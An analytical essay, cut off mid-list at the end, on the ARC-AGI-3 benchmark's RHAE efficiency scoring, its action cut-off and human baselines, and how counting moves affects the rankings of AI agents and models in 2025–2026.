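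An agent reaches the cap on a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. If it does that on levels 1 to 4 of a five-level game, those levels contribute 11.5 of the 15 units it needs. Level 5 must contribute the other 3.5, which requires a level score of 0.7. The agent can therefore use about 1.2 times the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game.

Earlier levels leave more room for error. If the agent got the maximum score on every other level, it could take 1.3 times the human count on level 4, nearly 1.6 times on level 3, or up to five times on level 1 or 2, and still get a full score for the game. Longer games leave even more room. In a ten-level game, the agent could take 1.75 times the human count on the last level if it reached the cap on the other nine.

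The allowance is small for an agent that is slow on several levels. The agent gains a bonus of 0.15 for each level at the cap and loses 0.75 for a level at twice the human count, so it needs five fast levels to make up for one slow level of the same weight. To score 100%, an agent must therefore still finish every level and match or beat the human baseline on most of the heavily weighted ones.

### The cut-off at five times the human count

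Running a frontier model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize cuts off runs on its official leaderboard at five times the human baseline for each level.

ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as a person takes, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is 4%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper illustrates squaring with an agent that scores 1% because it takes 100 actions where a person takes 10. On the official leaderboard, that agent would score 0 because ARC Prize would stop it after 50 actions.

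Critics objected to the limit as soon as the benchmark came out. Chollet replied that it exists only because of cost and makes almost no difference to the score. The paper also argues that the loss is negligible, because squaring leaves so little credit for a level that takes more than five times the human count. The agent does lose less than 4% of the marks for the level where it is stopped. But it has to finish each level to reach the next, so it also loses the marks for all the later levels.

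The size of that loss depends on which level the agent gets stuck on. The table shows a five-level game in which an agent uses as many moves as a human on four levels and would need six times as many as a human on the remaining level.

| Level that needs six times the human count | Game score with the cut-off | Game score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94% |
| 2 | 7% | 87% |
| 3 | 20% | 81% |
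| 4 | 40% | 74% |
| 5 | 67% | 68% |

The paper's argument holds for level 5, where the cut-off lowers the agent's score by one point, but on level 1 the agent loses nearly everything. Even on level 5, the agent can lose more if it was faster than the human on earlier levels. An agent with the maximum score on levels 1 to 4 has earned 77%, but its total is capped at 67% until it finishes the last level. If it could finish that level in six times the human number of moves, its score would rise to 78%, so the cut-off takes away 11 points.

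The table is an extreme case, because an agent that needs six times the human count on level 3 will often need extra moves on levels 4 and 5 too. If it took three times the human count on both, it would score 27% without the cut-off and 20% with it. The models that ARC Prize tested at the release all scored below 1%, and the cut-off probably lowered their scores even less, because they rarely got far into a game.

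Agents that explore at length early on and then play well lose the most. A first level may have a baseline of only 5 actions, which gives the agent 25 to find out what the controls do. An agent that would have understood the whole game after 40 actions gets the same score as one that would never have understood it. This is odd for a benchmark meant to measure learning, although a person needed only 5 actions on the same level.

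Han and colleagues provide some evidence of how action and time limits affect real scores. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, using a version of ARC Prize's minimal harness that showed it pictures instead of rows of numbers. With the official limits of five times the human action count per level and 12 hours of running time, the model scored 47.3%, and many runs hit a limit before finishing the game. The score rose to 51.7% when they allowed 2,000 actions and 48 hours per game, and loosening the limits further made little difference.

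The 4.4-point gain is not negligible, but the experiment can't show how much of it came from the action limit, because Han and colleagues loosened both limits at once. They also replaced the action limit instead of removing it. In 17 of the 25 games, the new limit of 2,000 actions is less than five times the human total, so an agent that was slow throughout could have run out of actions sooner than under the official rule. Chance may also have contributed to the gain. Three runs with the complete VISTA harness differed by only about 0.3 points, but they all scored about 99%, and a score around 50% has much more room to vary.

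## The human yardstick

RHAE compares the number of moves an agent makes on each level with h, the number a person needed. Setting h too low makes a competent agent look poor, while setting it too high makes a wasteful agent look as efficient as a person. The meaning of a score therefore depends on whose play was used to set h and what those people were trying to do.

### The San Francisco sessions

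ARC Prize recruited members of the general public and tested them in 90-minute sessions, held three days a week at its San Francisco centre. It did not tell them that the games had anything to do with AI. The participants varied in age, income and occupation, but ARC Prize did not try to match them to the wider population. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished.

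ARC Prize prompted players to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30. Few players seem to have needed that long, since the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. Players could restart their current level but couldn't go back to earlier ones.

A play counted as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions. ARC Prize also excluded a small group who rushed through the games and dropped the hard ones to try more of the easy ones, which it attributed to a misunderstanding of the bonus. Excluding these people makes sense if the aim is to see how someone who is trying learns a game. But the remaining group is more persistent than the general public, so the published solve rates are probably a little high.

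ARC Prize gives different numbers of participants. The paper reports 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while the post that released the human data gives 458. Chollet, defending the benchmark online, said about 500, which looks rounded. The smallest count may omit the excluded participants, or people who played only games that ARC Prize later rejected.

The discrepancy matters little, because no baseline uses data from hundreds of people. Participants played about nine games per session, and most games had ten to fifteen players. On some late levels, the baseline came from only two people.

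### From second place to the middle

When the benchmark came out, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among the first-time players. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize replaced it with the upper median action count among the players who completed the level. If the number of players is even, the upper median is the higher of the two middle counts. Suppose four players finish a level in 8, 12, 20 and 30 actions. The old baseline would be 12 and the new one 20, so an agent that takes 20 actions would score 36% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one.

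ARC Prize said it made the change because of luck and outliers. The old rule ignored the single best run, but the result could still be skewed if two of the ten players were lucky or exceptionally quick. The median is much less sensitive to such runs.

The new baseline and the higher cap together had a reported effect of about half a percentage point, but stronger agents could gain more. The leading models scored below 1% at the time, so even doubling their scores would have added less than a point. If every baseline rises by 10%, an agent scoring 40% moves up to about 48%, provided that none of its levels are near the cap.

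*Workspace Optimization* compared the published baselines for the 15 games that ARC Prize replaced on the same day. Their total rose by 11%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. The switch from second place to the median can't account for all the differences, because the games changed too. The total fell in two games, which the switch couldn't cause if the players and levels stayed the same.

The change also made no difference on the levels that the fewest people finished, because the upper median of two or three finishers is still second place. ARC Prize's table of human plays lists 11 such levels among the 183 public ones, including the last level of five games. In su15, only three of thirteen players got past level 4, so second place still sets the baseline on levels 5 to 9, which account for 78% of that game's weight.

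### A median of those who finished

The median represents an ordinary player only on levels that nearly everyone completes. All ten players finished r11l, so the baseline on its last level is the sixth-lowest move count out of ten. Only two of fourteen finished bp35, so the baseline on its last level is the second-lowest move count out of fourteen. The baseline becomes more demanding as players drop out, and the levels where most have dropped out have the highest weights.

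Leaving out the people who failed probably lowers the baseline, since many of them would have needed a lot of moves to finish. But ARC Prize had no easy alternative. Counting them as infinitely slow would have left no usable baseline for the last level in 19 of the 25 public games, because at least half the players never completed that level.

Small groups also make the baseline unreliable. Suppose three people finish a level in 40, 60 and 90 actions, which gives a baseline of 60. If the middle player had missed the session, the baseline would have been 90. An agent that takes 90 actions would score 44% against the first baseline and 100% against the second. After comparing ARC Prize's graphs of human play, momom2 similarly complained that the baseline is close to the best possible play in some places and may be far from it in others. Averaging over hundreds of levels should cancel out much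 of this noise, but not the effect of players dropping out.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game on their first attempt. The figure combines results from different people, since no one could have solved all 135 games in a 90-minute session.

Players fully solved the public games in 145 of 342 plays (42%). One game, lp85, had 54 plays because ARC Prize had already used it in the preview, and only 15 succeeded. Counting every game equally raises the average solve rate to 45%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished.

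Requiring two solvers also lets some very hard games through by chance. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games and sent the ones that failed back for revision, so a few of the final games may be harder than their results suggest. People can solve these games, since at least two testers did, but a new group of ten might do worse.

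The earlier ARC benchmarks had a similar gap between the share of tasks that at least one person solved and the average score. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 790 of the 800 public tasks in the original version were each solved by at least one person, while average accuracy on the public evaluation tasks was 64%. For the second version, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* put average human performance at 53% or lower.

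The solve rates may also understate what people can do. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so most players who failed stopped long before the time limit. Players earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved and had more games waiting, so giving up on a hard one could be sensible for them, while an agent has no such reason to stop.

At launch, ARC Prize contrasted 100% for humans with less than 1% for AI. The Decoder pointed out that the two figures use different scales. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is an RHAE score.

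### What a typical player would score

A fairer comparison would score people with the same formula as the agents. ARC Prize did this for the five players who finished re86. Four scored 100%, and the fifth, whose run was less efficient, scored 89%. The other players completed at most six of the eight levels, so they could not have scored above 58%.

The number of levels people completed also limits the average player's possible score across all the public games. ARC Prize lists results for only the ten best plays of each game. If the remaining players did as well as the table allows, and every player earned the maximum score for the levels they completed, the average would be about 64%. The true average must be lower because many players took more moves than the baseline.

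In *Tycho*, Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) ranked AI agents against 340 of the released human plays. An agent beat a human play if it completed more levels of the same game, or the same number in fewer moves. DreamTeam, which scored 38% on RHAE, beat about 40% of the human plays, and TELL, which scored 44%, beat about 53%. The median human play would therefore probably score a little over 40%.

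This is only an indirect estimate. The ranking puts completed levels before efficiency, and agents and people may do well in different games. Lehmann and colleagues also couldn't reconstruct one person's results across the 25 games, because the public files don't show which plays came from the same participant. momom2 estimated from the graphs, with an AI model's help, that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. The completion data rule out the top of that range for the public games.

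### Players had no reason to save moves

Neither the bonus nor the instructions encouraged players to save moves. The limited session time also favoured quick play, since a player who clicks around may finish sooner than one who thinks before each move.

The human counts are therefore probably higher than they would have been if people had tried to save moves, which raises the agents' scores. Suppose a typical player takes 20 actions when playing casually but 15 when trying to be efficient. An agent that takes 20 would score 100% against the casual count but only 56% against the efficient one. Paying half the players to save moves would show how large the difference is.

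The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a few players restarted a level after working out the solution, so that they could complete it more efficiently. The effect on the baseline depends on whether ARC Prize counted the moves made before the restart. If it did, restarting raised the count, and if it didn't, the count left out most of the exploration it was supposed to include.

The missing incentive matters most when an agent's developers know how the scoring works. Lehmann and colleagues designed their system, Tycho, on the principle that every move counts, and it can test a plan in a program before making any real moves. The human players didn't know they would be judged on moves. A model on the Standard harness is closer to their position because it gets the same instructions they did.

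The missing incentive makes the yardstick easier to match, while leaving out the people who failed makes it harder. The released plays don't show which effect is larger.

### Other possible yardsticks

ARC Prize could have chosen a different reference number from the same tests. The table shows how this would affect the score of an agent that takes 25 actions on an invented level, with the squared formula unchanged.

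| Yardstick | Reference number of actions | Agent's score | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal play with full knowledge | 10 | 16% | The agent wasted no moves, even on finding out the rules |
| Best first run | 14 | 31% | The agent matched the best newcomer on that level |
| Second-best first run | 16 | 41% | The agent matched a very good newcomer |
| Median first run among those who finished | 20 | 64% | The agent matched a typical successful newcomer |

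Optimal play is the most stable reference because it doesn't depend on which people were tested. During the 2025 preview, ARC Prize found that persistent players could practise until they reached the minimum number of moves. But a newcomer has to explore, so even an excellent learner would normally score below 100%. The *Witness* puzzle benchmark reports efficiency relative to the optimal number of moves as a supplementary figure.

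The best first run allows for exploration, but it is the most affected by luck. ARC Prize also combines the lowest counts from different people, so the total for a game may be lower than any one person's total.

A stronger yardstick would still help compare the best agents. Tycho scored 100% on the public games with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Lehmann and colleagues found that the Opus version matched or beat the best human play in all 25 games and the GPT version in 22, a difference that RHAE doesn't show.

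An expert baseline could come from people who have practised the game being tested, whose play will approach optimal, or from people who have played hundreds of other puzzle games and may be expert at learning new ones. Only the second group would qualify, because the benchmark requires players to be new to the game. ARC Prize didn't select participants for special skills, so its study provides no such baseline. With one, a score of 100% would mean that an agent learns as efficiently as a skilled puzzle player.

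### Which humans count as "human level"

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, critics objected that its human baseline did not represent an average person, since at the time it was the second-best result on each level. They added that the participants had signed up to solve puzzles. Chollet replied that the participants were regular people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas many AI benchmarks use experts with doctorates. He also said that the second-best result took well over the minimum number of moves and that most readers of the forum would beat it comfortably.

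This answers the complaint about whom ARC Prize recruited, but not the one about whose results it used as the baseline. A move count that only one player in ten beats isn't typical, even if all ten are ordinary people. Choosing the second-best result separately for each level made the baseline even harder to match, because the person who came second on one level might have come seventh on the next. ARC Prize conceded much of the critics' point when it changed the baseline three weeks later and said that the new one reflected "more typical human play".

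Others defended the high bar, arguing that general intelligence should be judged by what people can do as a group. That standard is reasonable for showing that AI can't yet do everything humans can. But showing that ordinary people find these games easy requires ordinary people's results, including those of people who gave up.

The choice of yardstick made little difference in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1% and a typical player would have scored far more under any of these baselines. It matters much more now that GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That is well below the score of the people who finished each level, but a typical player would probably score only a little over 40% on the public games. Astra's score comes from the semi-private games, and ARC Prize has released human plays only for the public ones, so the released data can't show whether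 Astra beat the typical player on the same games.

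## What counting moves does to the standing of AI agents

Counting moves changed the ranking of AI agents a great deal in 2025 but very little by the end of 2026. In ARC Prize's preview contest, agents that tried large numbers of actions completed the most levels, but when moves were counted, some of them ranked below agents that had completed far fewer. In the months that followed, models scored badly mainly because they left levels unfinished, and wasted moves lowered their scores much less. The best language models now finish nearly every level in fewer moves than people do, so ranking them by levels completed or by RHAE gives almost the same order.

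### Search agents in the 2025 preview contest

The contest ran for 30 days in the summer of 2025 and drew 12 entries. ARC Prize tested eight of them on private games and listed these seven as the top submissions.

| Agent | Approach | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Search guided by a neural network | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Search guided by rules and a neural network | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
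| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search over a graph of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a small purpose-built programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play combined with a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model that often crashed | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

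The first four agents all search by trying huge numbers of actions, with some filter to skip those unlikely to help. StochasticGoose used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. Blind Squirrel built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that led from one to another, and dropped actions that changed nothing or led in a circle. Each time it made progress, it labelled the earlier screens with their distance from that success and retrained a small neural network to prefer actions that shortened the distance.

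These four agents take the first four places by levels completed, but rank first, third, sixth and seventh by score. All three agents that used a language model scored higher than GuidedRandomAgent, although it had beaten a whole game and none of them had.

StochasticGoose ranked first on both measures. Dividing each agent's score by the number of levels it completed gives a rough measure of efficiency, which was 1.6 points per level for Fluxonian, 0.7 for StochasticGoose and 0.2 for GuidedRandomAgent. StochasticGoose still outscored Fluxonian because it completed more than three times as many levels. For scale, ARC Prize's charts of human play in the three public games stop at 600 actions per game, though some people needed more.

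The formula that ARC Prize released in 2026 might have reversed this result, because it squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, which the contest didn't do. If each agent had been equally efficient on every level it completed, squaring would have put Fluxonian nearly 50% ahead of StochasticGoose (8.04² ÷ 5 is 12.9, while 12.58² ÷ 18 is 8.8). The 2026 formula also gives later levels more weight, which would have helped StochasticGoose because it completed more of them. The data aren't enough to tell which effect would have been larger.

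### Why language models started below 1%

ARC Prize concluded from the contest that random search could beat some preview games too easily, and it made the released games harder to beat that way. The leading language models did very badly on the released games. In ARC Prize's results for the semi-private games, as *Schema* compiles them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which both came out in April 2026, scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

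The squared penalty can explain only a small part of these low scores, because the models lost most of their points on levels they did not finish. Under the official cut-off, a model earns at least 4% of the marks for any level it finishes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in total, so it can have finished at most about 11% of the levels, counted by weight (0.43 ÷ 0.04). Unfinished levels must therefore account for at least 89 of the 99.6 points it lost. The same calculation for Opus 4.7 gives at least 95 of 99.8 points. Both figures assume that the models used every move allowed on each level they finished, so the true share of points lost on unfinished levels is probably higher.

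Two of Opus 4.7's public games show exactly how many points it lost on unfinished levels and how many on extra moves. In ka59, it finished only the first of seven levels and scored 2.04%. That level carries 1/28 of the weight, or 3.6%, so Opus lost 96.4 points on the other six levels and 1.5 on extra moves in the first. In ar25, it finished only the first of eight levels and scored 0.15%, losing 97.2 points on unfinished levels and 2.6 on extra moves.

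Extra moves matter more for the order of models that all score close to zero. Opus could have scored 2.8% on ar25 at human pace, but it scored 0.15% because it took a little over four times the human number of moves. Gaps between such low scores can also come from very few levels. Finishing the first level of one six-level game at human pace adds about 0.09 points to a semi-private total, so GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 equals about three such levels.

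Wasted moves can also leave a level unfinished, because the cut-off can stop a model that was about to succeed. But replays suggest that the models were usually far from succeeding. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' recorded reasoning with it across 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. The official test had not returned GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize reran that model in a mode that made it describe its thinking.

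Most often, the models noticed what an action did but failed to work out a rule from it. In cd82, Opus had seen by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint. But it never planned to turn the container and then dip it, and it scored 0%. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training. In ls20, the player has to match a symbol, but GPT-5.5 treated it as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing that idea.

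Opus tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory and acting on it with confidence, while GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. In ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed that objects moved as mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Neither a solve rate nor a move count would show this difference between the models.

ARC Prize also found that a model could finish a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, and its score implies a human baseline of about 28. That efficiency of 0.76 looks like competent play, even though Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported its character. The mistake happened not to matter on that level, but level 2 required matching shapes and pushing things, and Opus never recovered. Both scores gave it credit for a level it had misread, although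 the weighting kept that credit small.

### Where the two scores meet

Stronger models and better harnesses raised scores within a few months. *Schema* compares three harnesses on the 25 public games and reports both games won and RHAE. On ARC Prize's basic interface, the four model configurations won between zero and six games and scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. The second harness was the coding tool from each model's maker, which lets the model run programs and keep notes. With it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won 14 games and scored 58.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort won 15 and scored 62.3%. With the Schema harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, both won all 25 games; Fable 5 scored 99.2% and Sol scored 96.7%.

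The share of games won is close to RHAE in all four cases. Fable 5 won 56% of the games in its coding tool and had an RHAE score of 58.7%, while Sol won 60% and scored 62.3%. Part of this agreement is a coincidence, because credit for unfinished games raises RHAE while extra moves lower it, and neither affects the number of wins.

The two measures also give the same answer on whether these models beat an ordinary player. OpenAI estimated from the released logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, and people solved about 45% of the games on average. Fable 5 and Sol were well below both figures on the basic interface and above both in their coding tools. These games may have been in the models' training data, which would favor the models in this comparison.

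Weaker agents lose points both by leaving levels unfinished and by using extra moves on levels they complete. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes SARBLOH, which runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a single graphics processor. The model writes short Python programs, each of which can send up to 100 moves. In its longer public run, SARBLOH completed 143 of the 183 levels and scored 59.4%. On the levels it completed, it used a median of 0.77 times the human baseline number of moves, and it matched or beat the baseline on 66% of them.

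Of the 40.6 points that SARBLOH lost, Banwait attributed 20.1 to levels it never reached, 9.2 to levels where it got stuck, and 11.3 to extra moves on completed levels. SARBLOH lost that much to extra moves, even though its median move count was below the human level, because it used more moves than people on a third of the levels it completed and got only limited credit for using fewer on the rest.

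The points lost in the Schema runs can be split the same way. Each game's completion ceiling shows how many points the agent lost to unfinished levels, and extra moves account for the rest.

| Run on the public games | Levels completed (of 183) | RHAE | Points lost to unfinished levels | Points lost to extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARBLOH, longer run | 143 | 59.4% | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| Schema with Claude Opus 4.8 | 175 | 86.1% | 6.1 | 7.8 |
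| Schema with GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 179 | 91.8% | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Schema with GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 183 | 96.7% | 0 | 3.3 |
| Schema with Claude Fable 5 | 183 | 99.2% | 0 | 0.8 |

Runs that completed more levels also lost fewer points to extra moves, so RHAE ranks these five in the same order as a count of levels, except that it separates the runs tied at 183 levels. As runs improve, the loss from unfinished levels shrinks faster than the loss from extra moves. Unfinished levels cause 72% of SARBLOH's loss, less than half of Opus 4.8's, and none of the loss in the last two runs. Strong agents therefore lose few points, and most of those are lost to extra moves.

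SARBLOH's other full run is an exception to this agreement. It completed 138 levels, five fewer than the longer run, but its RHAE score was 63.5%, 4.1 points higher. Its median action count on completed levels was also lower, at 0.68 times the baseline. The higher score may reflect fewer wasted moves, but it may also reflect which levels the run completed, because one late level can outweigh several early ones.

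Banwait attributes the 29.3 points from unfinished levels to misperception. On levels where SARBLOH got stuck, it rewrote its stated goal a median of eight times, compared with once on levels it completed. In vc33 it declared a level unsolvable after 739 actions and then made 1,240 more. This is good evidence that the agent was lost, but an agent can also get lost by reasoning badly about a screen it has read correctly. The shorter run, unlike the longer one, had SARBLOH's image-analysis module switched on, but the runs differed in other ways too, and Banwait treats the comparison as only suggestive.

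### When both agents finish

A move count is most useful for comparing agents that complete the same levels. Fable 5 and Sol at maximum effort both won all 25 games with the Schema harness, so their solve rates are the same. But Fable 5 took 9,835 actions in total and Sol took 10,714, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline.

RHAE separates Sol and Fable 5 by 2.5 points. Sol got full marks in 21 games and Fable 5 in 19. But Fable 5's worst score was 93.5%, while Sol scored 60.9% in bp35, where it took 1,347 actions compared with a human total of 651. That game accounts for almost half of the points Sol lost. Someone who wants an agent that is usually perfect might prefer Sol, and someone who wants to avoid bad runs would prefer Fable 5.

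Sol's total actions in a game can be a poor guide to its score. It took 900 actions in tn36, nearly three times the human total, and still scored 87.0%. In bp35 it took only about twice the human total but scored much lower. This is probably because it wasted most of its moves in tn36 on a few levels, or on early ones with little weight. Wasted moves on a level can reduce only that level's share of the score.

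*Schema* also includes an experiment that uses action counts to find out why its harness works. With Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions, the full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model wrote its rules in prose instead of a program, to 62.3% when it couldn't check its rules against past moves, and to 59.2% when it couldn't search for plans inside the program. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped a plan at the first wrong prediction.

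These averages are very noisy. In the main test, the full system with the same model averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points more than in this experiment. Either chance or some difference in the set-up must account for that difference, which is larger than the 10.6-point gap between the full system and the version without checking.

Single levels from the experiment are easier to interpret. On level 5 of cn04, the player has to fit together pieces that can rotate, one of which grows. The full system took 279 actions and the version with prose notes took 1,219. On level 5 of ls20, the full system took 65 actions and the version without planning took 233. Both systems finished the level in each comparison, so a solve rate would have scored them the same.

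The ls20 case also shows that a high move count doesn't always mean slow learning. The version without planning started the level with a program that correctly reproduced all 252 of its earlier moves, so it had a good grasp of the rules it had encountered. It took more than three times as many moves because it worked out its routes by hand.

On level 2 of ls20, extra moves and an unfinished attempt had the same cause. The version that didn't stop at wrong predictions planned as if it could use refuelling stations more than once. The station vanished on the first move of a 43-move plan, contradicting that assumption, but the agent played the other 42 moves and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of that version's moves came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

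### The efficiency gap that ARC Prize expected

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI agents to keep wasting moves even once they could finish the games. That would have made efficiency a lasting difference between people and machines, and therefore worth scoring. But in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, using the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize acknowledged that its prediction had failed and described the pattern in frontier models as closer to binary, in that once a model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays with human efficiency. Brute-force agents still wasted moves, as ARC Prize had expected.

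The cut-off turns very slow successes into failures, which could make results look more binary than they are. But it can't explain Astra's result, because a model can take one to five times the human move count and still finish, and Astra's count fell in that range on only about 4% of levels.

A small experiment by Banwait fits the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20, which takes people about 10 actions. When it received the screen as rows of numbers, it made 200 to 300 moves and never finished. It finished in 12 to 24 actions when it received a picture, in 12 with a description of the layout added, and in 6 when it could also write code. Banwait tried each version only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but all three successful runs were quick, taking 24 actions or fewer.

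Agents sometimes complete levels using more actions than people do. SARBLOH, which was limited to 2,000 actions per game but had no limit per level, was slower than people on about a third of the levels it completed. Han and colleagues also made their agent much less efficient by rendering the public games in 3D. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 84.1%, but it took 20,640 actions, 20% more than the human total for the ordinary versions. A model's efficiency therefore depends on both how easily it can read the screen and how well it understands the rules. ARC Prize's finding applies to strong models on screens they can read easily.

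There is a plausible reason why models that understand these games also solve them efficiently. The human baseline includes the moves people lost to wandering, forgetting things and taking detours. Once a model has worked out the rules, it can often plan a near-perfect route, so it can explore for as many moves as a person did and still use fewer overall. Persistence without understanding rarely gets a model through the later levels, because the designers built them to prevent that.

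### Telling agents apart near 100%

Once an agent uses as few moves as people do, RHAE becomes a weighted solve rate. Suppose an agent finishes the first five levels of a six-level game and gets stuck on the last. Its completion ceiling is 15/21, or 71.4%, and it gets that score whether it matches the human baseline on all five levels or takes half as many moves.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of new models up to 20 November 2026. The table's last column converts each model's missing percentage into whole games, based on 55 semi-private games.

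| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Shortfall in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | 50.7 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 38.4 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% | 0.03 |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | 15.2 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | 2.0 |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 1.4 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 1.3 |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | 0.5 |
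| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | 0 |

The jump in scores between July and September is partly due to a change of harness. GPT-6's score comes from the Provider Adapter, and the model scored much lower on the Standard harness. ARC Prize doesn't label the harness in this list, so the later scores may not be directly comparable with the July ones.

The highest scores still show whether a model finished every level. If the semi-private games have six to ten levels, like the public ones, then a model that fails only the last level of a ten-level game loses 18% of that game's score, or 0.33 points of the total. GPT-6 lost only 0.05 points, so it must have finished every level of all 55 games and lost those points through extra moves. GPT-6.2 also finished every level.

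A slightly lower score is ambiguous. Gemini 4 Carbon lost 0.91 points, and it could have failed the last level of two long games or finished every level but used extra moves on several. These are different weaknesses, and readers can't tell which one Carbon has unless ARC Prize publishes the number of completed levels beside the score.

Below the leading group, ARC-AGI-3 scores still vary widely, including among some models that do well on the older, non-interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In October 2026, a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%, and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 61.8% and 0.17%.

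Total actions can still separate agents that all score 100%. An agent that exactly matched the human baseline on every public level would take 17,135 actions and score 100%. Han and colleagues got the same score from Claude Opus 5 in 7,302 actions. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, by the software company Agno, lists two perfect runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, with 7,189 and 7,891 actions. Sol had notes from earlier runs both times, so its counts don't measure how many actions it needs when it first sees the levels, and they don't show that it learns faster than Opus 5.

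Total actions are only comparable between agents that finish the same levels. On ARC Prize's official interface, GPT-5.6 Sol used 10,619 actions on the public games, far fewer than people did, and scored 13.3%. Han and colleagues point out, about a similar run, that a total can be low because the runs stopped before finishing the games. Even among agents that finish everything, a total gives the most weight to the longest games, which level-by-level scoring was meant to avoid.

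### The contest on limited hardware

Scores in ARC Prize's 2026 contest have stayed much lower than those of the commercial models. Entrants must run their agents without internet access, on one graphics processor, and get through all the hidden games in nine hours. The top two entries at the first milestone, on 30 June, scored 1.21% and 0.87%. The winner was Duck, a language-model agent from Tufa Labs, which won the preview contest with StochasticGoose.

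Banwait reports an official score of 16.53% for SARBLOH on the hidden games. An early version had scored between 0% and 0.27%, and in ten games it had restarted levels more than 350 times without finishing one. Banwait describes the later result as 13.7 times better than Duck's, but Duck's contest entry used an older model. When both systems ran the same model on the same hardware, SARBLOH completed 143 public levels in one pass and Duck completed 129 across four parallel passes. The agents' designs therefore explain much less of the gap than the contest scores suggest.

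SARBLOH's score of about 60% on the public games was also a poor predictor of its contest result. Banwait had access to some of those games while developing the agent, and the hidden set may be harder. ARC Prize mentions that one of the first milestone's prize-winners also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict a place on the leaderboard.

SARBLOH also shows how the scoring rule affects what developers build. It has 25 games in progress but can run only ten at a time, so a scheduler picks which game goes next. The scheduler bases the current level's value on its weight in RHAE and lowers that value as the agent makes moves. After 25 actions the level counts for a quarter of its original value, and a game the agent explores slowly waits behind the others. Under a solve rate, a level would be worth the same however many moves the agent had made, and the only reason to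 switch games would be that the agent looked unlikely to finish the level.

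## What the move count leaves out: computation, tools, memory and prior exposure

RHAE counts only moves, so an agent can reason at length, run programs or search its notes without a penalty. This gives developers a strong reason to replace moves with computation wherever they can.

### Replacing moves with computation

An agent can save the most moves by writing a program that simulates the game and searching it for a plan. *Schema* gives an example from level 3 of ls20, where the agent's program matched 138 of the 139 recorded moves. It had predicted that the key the player carries would stay orange, but in the game the key turned blue. After the agent added a rule for the object that changes colours, the program matched all 139. A search on the same level examined 2,496 simulated positions and found a 15-move route to the end. RHAE counts the 15 moves but none of the simulated ones.

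GPT-6 Astra did something similar in tu93, the maze game with guards and patrols, when ARC Prize ran it in the PRO-LONG harness. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, describe a simple design. After every move, the harness adds an entry to a text file with the level, the agent's plan, the action and the complete new grid. The agent can search this file or write programs that read it. ARC Prize lists the programs Astra wrote for tu93:

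1. Astra started with movement and wrote `maze_solver.py`. A program like this typically checks every square one step from the player, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, which gives the shortest route.
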